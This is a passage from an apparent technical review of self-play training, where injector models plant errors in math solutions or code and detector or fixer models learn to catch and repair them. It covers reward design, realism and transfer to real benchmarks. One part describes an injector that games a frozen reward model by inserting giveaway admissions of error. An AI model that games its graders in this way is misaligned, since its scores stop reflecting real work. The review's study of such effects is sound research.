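Chen and colleagues have the injector name an error type from a list of five, but nothing in the reward keeps its choices balanced. The injector could learn to name the same type every time, since training reinforces the choice together with the edit.

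Designers could close this gap by choosing the error type at random and comparing attempts only with others of the same type. A unit error would no longer compete with an arithmetic slip that the detector misses more often. Some attempts would fail because the assigned type doesn't fit the step (not every step has units to confuse, for example), and the list of types would exclude any kind of error the designers had not thought of.

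Balancing errors across types doesn't guarantee variety within each type. In one of Tava's runs, the attacks became more evenly spread over the categories while the average distance between attacks of the same category fell from 0.208 to 0.130. Varied source material may help. Chen and colleagues take their correct solutions from models of different families and sizes (7 to 32 billion parameters), so the injector has to fit its errors to several styles of reasoning.

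Another option is to reduce the reward for common kinds of error. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward for an outcome by the probability that the model produces it, which leads the model to produce each outcome in proportion to its reward. If one kind of error escapes detection 60% of the time and another 50%, the injector would use them about 55% and 45% of the time instead of settling on the first. This requires a reliable way to recognise the kind of error. The injector's own labels aren't reliable, because it could plant the same sign error under five different names.

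## Do the planted errors get harder, and do detectors learn to find real ones?

An injector that learns many ways of planting errors may still plant errors that are no harder than before, or that differ from those a detector will encounter in use. Designers therefore need to measure whether later injectors plant harder errors, and whether training on those errors helps a detector find real ones.

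### Why a falling detection rate proves little

Suppose the detector catches 70% of the planted errors at the start of training and 50% at the end. Both models changed in between, so the fall alone doesn't show that the planted errors formed a curriculum. Testing an early version of one model against a late version of the other separates the possible explanations. The table gives invented detection rates for three training histories, each with the same fall from 70% to 50%.

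| What happened | Late detector, early injector | Early detector, late injector |
|---|---|---|
| Only the injector changed, and its errors got harder | 70% | 50% |
| Only the detector changed, and it got worse | 50% | 70% |
| Both improved, the injector more | 85% | 30% |

A steady detection rate is just as ambiguous, since both models may have improved equally or neither may have improved at all.

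Freezing one player has limits too. A late detector that flags everything would catch every error from the early injector, so the test must also include correct work to reveal false alarms. A late injector can beat an early detector by making a single trick more elaborate, like the increasingly long chains of problems that Wei and colleagues describe.

### Tests against frozen opponents

Choi and colleagues tested both the injector and the fixer in their repair game, which rewards bugs of moderate difficulty. A frozen fixer repaired a shrinking share of the bugs as the injector trained, and later fixers repaired a growing share of the bugs from a frozen injector, so both roles had improved at the game. Allamanis and colleagues had earlier found a smaller effect with BugLab, where they tested only the injector.

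Chen and colleagues' results in mathematics are more mixed. Their injector's valid errors escaped the original detector more often after one round of training, but the rate fell from 32.5% to 30.3% after a second. The injector did become more reliable, so among all its attempts, including those that produced no valid error, the share that fooled the original detector rose from about 4% to 10% over the two rounds.

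The detector also improved, missing far fewer of the same injector's errors after one round of training than before. Part of that improvement probably came from flagging steps more readily, because the trained detector also accepted fewer correct steps on one of the human-labelled test sets.

Juneja and colleagues illustrate their injector's progress with the die puzzle. After 500 training steps, the injector miscounted the odd faces. After 1,000, it doubled every face following an odd roll, although the rule doubles only odd faces. After 3,000, it took the plain average.

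The errors become less obvious, but this is only one puzzle, and the ranking comes from the researchers' comments rather than a detector's verdicts. The injector also edited different steps. The miscount is in the step that calculates the chance of an odd roll, while the plain average is in the step that combines the two cases, the only place that mistake is possible. Testing saved copies of the injector on many problems against one frozen detector would give much stronger evidence.

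### Comparing rewards with the same examiners

A frozen opponent can also show which reward produces harder errors, as in *Hide and Seek with LLMs*. Three injectors started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and trained with the same settings but different rewards. The first got no reward for deception. The second was rewarded for persuading a frozen reward model, an approach taken from Kirchner and colleagues. The third played the full Hide and Seek Game (HSG). Five fixed models then tried to diagnose and correct the injectors' answers to 94 problems.

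| Injector's training | Failed corrections | Answers free of obvious flaws |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for deception | 27.4% | just over half |
| Frozen reward model | 38.5% | at most 5.4% |
| HSG | 56.2% | 92.6% |

The last column excludes two kinds of obvious flaw. In a "result shift", the reasoning is sound but the final answer has been changed. In "explicit contamination", the text contains an obvious mistake or a hint that reveals the error. Result shifts appeared in 31.9% of the first injector's answers, and explicit contamination in 94.6% of the second's. The paper attributes the contamination to the reward model, which tended to score answers highly if they contained an admission of the mistake or began correctly before going wrong. A frozen judge never learns to penalise such answers, so the injector can keep getting high scores for them.

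Because the starting model and settings were the same, this experiment isolates the effect of the injector's feedback. It doesn't show which part of that feedback helped, since HSG differs from the second method both in having an opponent that learns and in rewarding failed corrections. The choice of model version may also have favoured HSG. The researchers kept the HSG version whose errors were corrected least often, which is almost the measure used in the table, and they don't say whether they chose the other two injectors the same way.

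The figures for the first two injectors are also hard to reconcile. Nearly all of the second injector's answers contained a giveaway, yet they were harder to correct than the first injector's, about half of which had no obvious flaw. Whether a correction fails must therefore depend on something besides how well the error is hidden.

### Harder bugs can be less realistic

Realism, meaning how closely planted errors resemble the ones a model will meet in use, is separate from validity and difficulty. A validity check establishes that an error is real, and a low repair rate indicates that it is hard, but neither establishes that anyone would make the error by accident. Suppose a function charges the wrong amount only when the customer's name has exactly 17 letters. A test could expose this bug, and a fixer might struggle to find it, but programmers don't make such mistakes.

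Choi and colleagues built the benchmark BugSourceBench to measure whether repair skills carry over to realistic bugs. Its main test set has 127 programming tasks, each with four faulty programs: one with bugs planted by people, one drafted by a model and edited by people, one failed attempt by a 7B model, and one failed attempt by a 20B model. The four programs for each task share the same instructions and tests, so differences in the repair rate must come from the bugs.

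With the standard game, repair rates on these bugs rose early in training and later fell. The fall was largest for the two kinds of bug that involved people. Meanwhile, the models kept improving against frozen versions of each other. A game can therefore produce a genuine curriculum and still make a model worse at repairing the errors the designers care about.

The size of the decline is uncertain. In the main comparison, the model trained with the standard game repaired 63.7% of the bugs planted by people, compared with 58.3% for the starting model. Choi and colleagues chose which version of a model to test by its score on 81 other tasks, which probably favours versions from before the worst of the decline. In a second comparison in the same paper, the model trained with the standard game repaired only 31.7% of these bugs, and Choi and colleagues don't explain the difference. When they repeated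 the experiment with another starting model, the score fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, a difference of one bug.

Two simple changes did not solve the problem. Giving the injector and the fixer separate weights left the average repair rate about the same, at 19.6% compared with 20.9% for shared weights in the second comparison. Restricting the injector to ready-made code changes, much as BugLab does, gave an average repair rate of 23.4%, below the starting model's 25.8%, and such small, tidy edits are not necessarily realistic.

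### Rewarding resemblance to real bugs

Choi and colleagues' solution, Anchored Self-Play, uses a pool of 900 reference bugs drawn equally from the four sources but from separate tasks. It changes the training of both roles.

In some rounds, the fixer practises on a reference bug instead of a planted one. The injector isn't updated on those rounds, because it didn't write the bug. When Choi and colleagues updated it anyway, the average repair rate was 33.6% instead of 36.1%.

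The injector receives an additional reward for planting bugs that resemble the reference bugs:

1. An embedding model turns the injector's edit (the difference between the correct and the faulty program) into a list of numbers.
2. The method finds the five most similar edits in the reference pool and averages their similarity to the new edit. Rescaling gives a score *s* between 0 and 1.
3. It subtracts *B*, a running average of the scores of recent bugs.
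4. A valid bug earns its usual reward plus 0.2 × (*s* − *B*), with a limit on how large the difference in brackets can count.

The additional term stays between -0.2 and 0.2, so realism can't make up for the wrong difficulty. A bug of the right difficulty gets a reward of at least 0.8, while one that the fixer always or never repairs gets at most 0.

The additional term for realism can still have a strong effect, because training compares the rewards of the four bugs planted in the same program. Suppose all four have the right difficulty and similarity scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. Without the term, they earn equal rewards and the injector learns nothing. With it, a 0.1 difference in similarity changes the reward by only 0.02, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the rewards into advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. When all the bugs are suitably difficult,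 the injector therefore learns only from their differences in realism.

Choi and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together. The table gives average repair rates across the four sources.

| | Standard injector reward | Similarity reward added |
|---|---|---|
| Fixer practises on planted bugs only | 29.1% | 30.9% |
| Reference bugs mixed in | 29.5% | 36.1% |

The bottom row isolates the effect of the injector's reward, because both versions mix in reference bugs and only one rewards similarity. The difference is 6.6 points, or about 34 of the 508 test bugs. Mixing in reference bugs alone added only about 2 repaired bugs and the similarity reward alone about 9, and either gain could be chance. The combined effect may be larger because the similarity reward depends only on the five nearest reference bugs, so an injector can earn it while staying close to one small group. Mixing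 would then give the fixer practice on the rest.

The full method repaired 12.6 points more of the 7B model's own mistakes than the standard game did, and 8.7 points more of the 20B model's. On bugs planted by people, it gained only 1.3 points, or fewer than two bugs, even though the decline there had been the most worrying.

The reference bugs also come from the same four sources as the test bugs, so the gains partly reflect practice on similar bugs. On DebugBench, an outside collection of 1,340 faulty Python programs, the starting model repaired 55.0%, the standard game raised that to 58.7%, and the full method raised it to 60.3%. Most of that gain came from the standard game, although the full method reached 66.3% when training used DebugBench's own tasks.

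What counts as a realistic error depends on which errors the designers expect. A pool containing only the bugs that involved people gave the best result on bugs planted by people (67.5%), but only 11% to 12% on the models' own mistakes, compared with 21.3% for the mixed pool. As few as 50 reference bugs helped, so the method doesn't require a large collection.

In all of these results, the fixer knows the program is faulty. Realism could matter more for a detector, which might learn to flag code because it looks odd and miss ordinary mistakes in normal-looking code.

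### Do detectors find real mistakes in mathematics?

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They tested their detector on steps that language models had written while trying to solve problems. Human experts had labelled the steps, half of which were correct. The tests used 3,400 steps from ProcessBench, taken from the solutions of 12 models, and 2,682 from PRM800K. Another 1,542 came from DeltaBench, which has much longer solutions, although the detector was trained only on short ones. Each score is the average of the detector's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps.

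| Test set | Before the game | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| DeltaBench | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |

The detector learned something that carries over to real mistakes. On ProcessBench, it beat the 75.2% scored by the reasoning model that drafted its first training critiques. PRM800K is a weaker test of transfer because the detector's initial training used human labels from the same dataset.

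The injector's reward can explain only part of these gains. In the first round, the detector trained on errors from an injector that had not yet learned from the game. The reward for evasion could therefore affect the detector only in the second round, which added 0.9 points on ProcessBench, 3.0 on PRM800K and 1.7 on DeltaBench. The second round also roughly doubled the detector's training data, so even these gains may not come from harder errors. On ProcessBench, choosing training examples that pair right and wrong verdicts about the same step raised the first-round score from 75.0% to 76.8%, a larger gain than the second round added.

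A higher average doesn't necessarily mean that the detector finds more errors. On DeltaBench, the detector became better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones, even though the share of incorrect steps it flagged fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The improvement came from accepting more of the correct steps, 68.2% instead of 45.9%. Most of the gain on PRM800K over the two rounds also came from fewer false alarms.

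Chen and colleagues tested one change to the injector's reward, which was to leave out failed edits. They measured its effect on the injector but didn't train a detector against the resulting errors. They also didn't break down the detector's results by the five error types, so it is unclear whether the detector improved on all of them.

Juneja and colleagues mostly measure detection indirectly, by counting how many problems a solver gets right when the detector checks its steps and the solver has up to five tries at each step. The strongest rival detector started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and was trained on step labels from a tree search.

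They report an average gain of 3.4 points over this rival across five mathematics benchmarks and four solvers, but the individual scores in their results give an average gain of 2.3 points. One of the rival's printed averages, 72.6, also looks wrong, because the five scores it summarises have a mean of 79.9.

On MATH500, which resembles the training problems, the new detector did worse than the rival by 0.9 points on average. It did better on the other four benchmarks, with the largest gain, 5.2 points, on OlympiadBench. This fits the idea that an injector prepares a detector for unfamiliar problems, but the experiment compares two entire training methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the injector's reward.

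Two further tests support the claim that the detector improved. On a subset of PRM800K, it agreed with human labels more often than the other detectors did. Juneja and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-parameter solver using the detectors' scores as a reward, and the solver did 4.4 points better on average with the new detector than with the rival. This second test is demanding because the solver earns a reward for any mistake the detector misses.

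An example from chemistry is less convincing. The detector reportedly flagged a solution for using centimetres where the formula needed metres, but the unit conversion and pressures in the printed solution are correct. Either the paper shows a corrected version, or the detector raised a false alarm.

Juneja and colleagues also varied the models in each role. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-2-13B in both roles raised solver accuracy by about 3.8 points, and enlarging the injector helped more than enlarging the detector. They suggest that a larger injector plants a wider range of errors. However, Llama-2-13B is older and generally weaker at mathematics, so the benefit may have come from the injector making different mistakes from the detector, not from its size. The experiment didn't test the effect of the injector's reward, which stayed the same throughout.

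*Hide and Seek with LLMs* reports the largest improvements, but only on planted errors. Five models tried to fix answers from the HSG injector, first using their own diagnosis and then using one from the trained detector. The trained detector's diagnoses raised their success rates by 16.8 to 31.4 points. GPT-4o's rate rose from 35.6% to 67.0%.

The test errors came from the same game used to train the detector, so they don't show whether it would find ordinary mistakes. The detector also reads the reference answer in this game, and a diagnosis can reveal that answer. GPT-4o compared the diagnoses directly on 94 problems and judged 59 to 73 of the comparisons to be ties, depending on the model. The researchers trained injectors with three different rewards but didn't compare detectors trained against each injector.

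### Do planted bugs prepare a model for real software?

The strongest evidence of transfer comes from Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), the repair game of Wei and colleagues. Their trained model scored 10.4 points higher than the starting model on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems, and 7.8 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731. In both collections, people describe the problems in ordinary language, but the model had trained only on bugs described by tests, so the kind of instruction was unfamiliar as well as the bugs.

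Wei and colleagues also trained the same starting model on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected, using the same code environments and settings. SSR outperformed that version throughout training, so planted bugs can train a model better than human-written tasks, at least for repair.

The comparison doesn't show that SSR's reward for difficult bugs was responsible for the result. A separate test of that reward found almost no benefit over rewarding valid bugs alone.

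A continuing supply of new bugs may matter more. Wei and colleagues trained one version of the model only to repair bugs saved from earlier games, leaving out duplicates and bugs that no attempt had solved. It did worse than the model trained on the full game. But it also had no practice at planting bugs, which involves finding the tests and working out which changes break the program. Training only to plant bugs lowered the model's repair score, though planting might still help when combined with repair. Designers could separate the two explanations by training a fixer on new bugs from a separate injector that keeps learning.
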